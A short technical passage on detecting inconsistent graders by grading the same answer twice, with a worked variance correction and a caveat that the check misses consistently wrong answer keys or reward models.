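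Grading the same answer twice is a simpler way to detect an inconsistent grader. It applies the earlier idea of holding the student's choices fixed while redrawing the chance events. If independent gradings of the same answer disagree a share d of the time, the grader's inconsistency contributes d/2 to the variance of the grades. The corrected score is therefore

p(1−p) − d/2

For the coin-flip grader, d is 0.5, so the score is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the hard problem with a reliable grader, d is 0 and the score stays at 0.09. The estimate of d will be rough with only eight answers, but grading an answer again often takes less compute than generating a new one. The same correction works for tests that fail at random.

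Grading twice does not catch a wrong answer key or a reward model that always makes the same mistake, because the second grade will match the first. A question asking for the average of 1, 2, 2 and 7 would also pass this check if the answer key were always 3. To find the ambiguity, someone has to ask whether 2, which is both the median and the mode, is a defensible answer.
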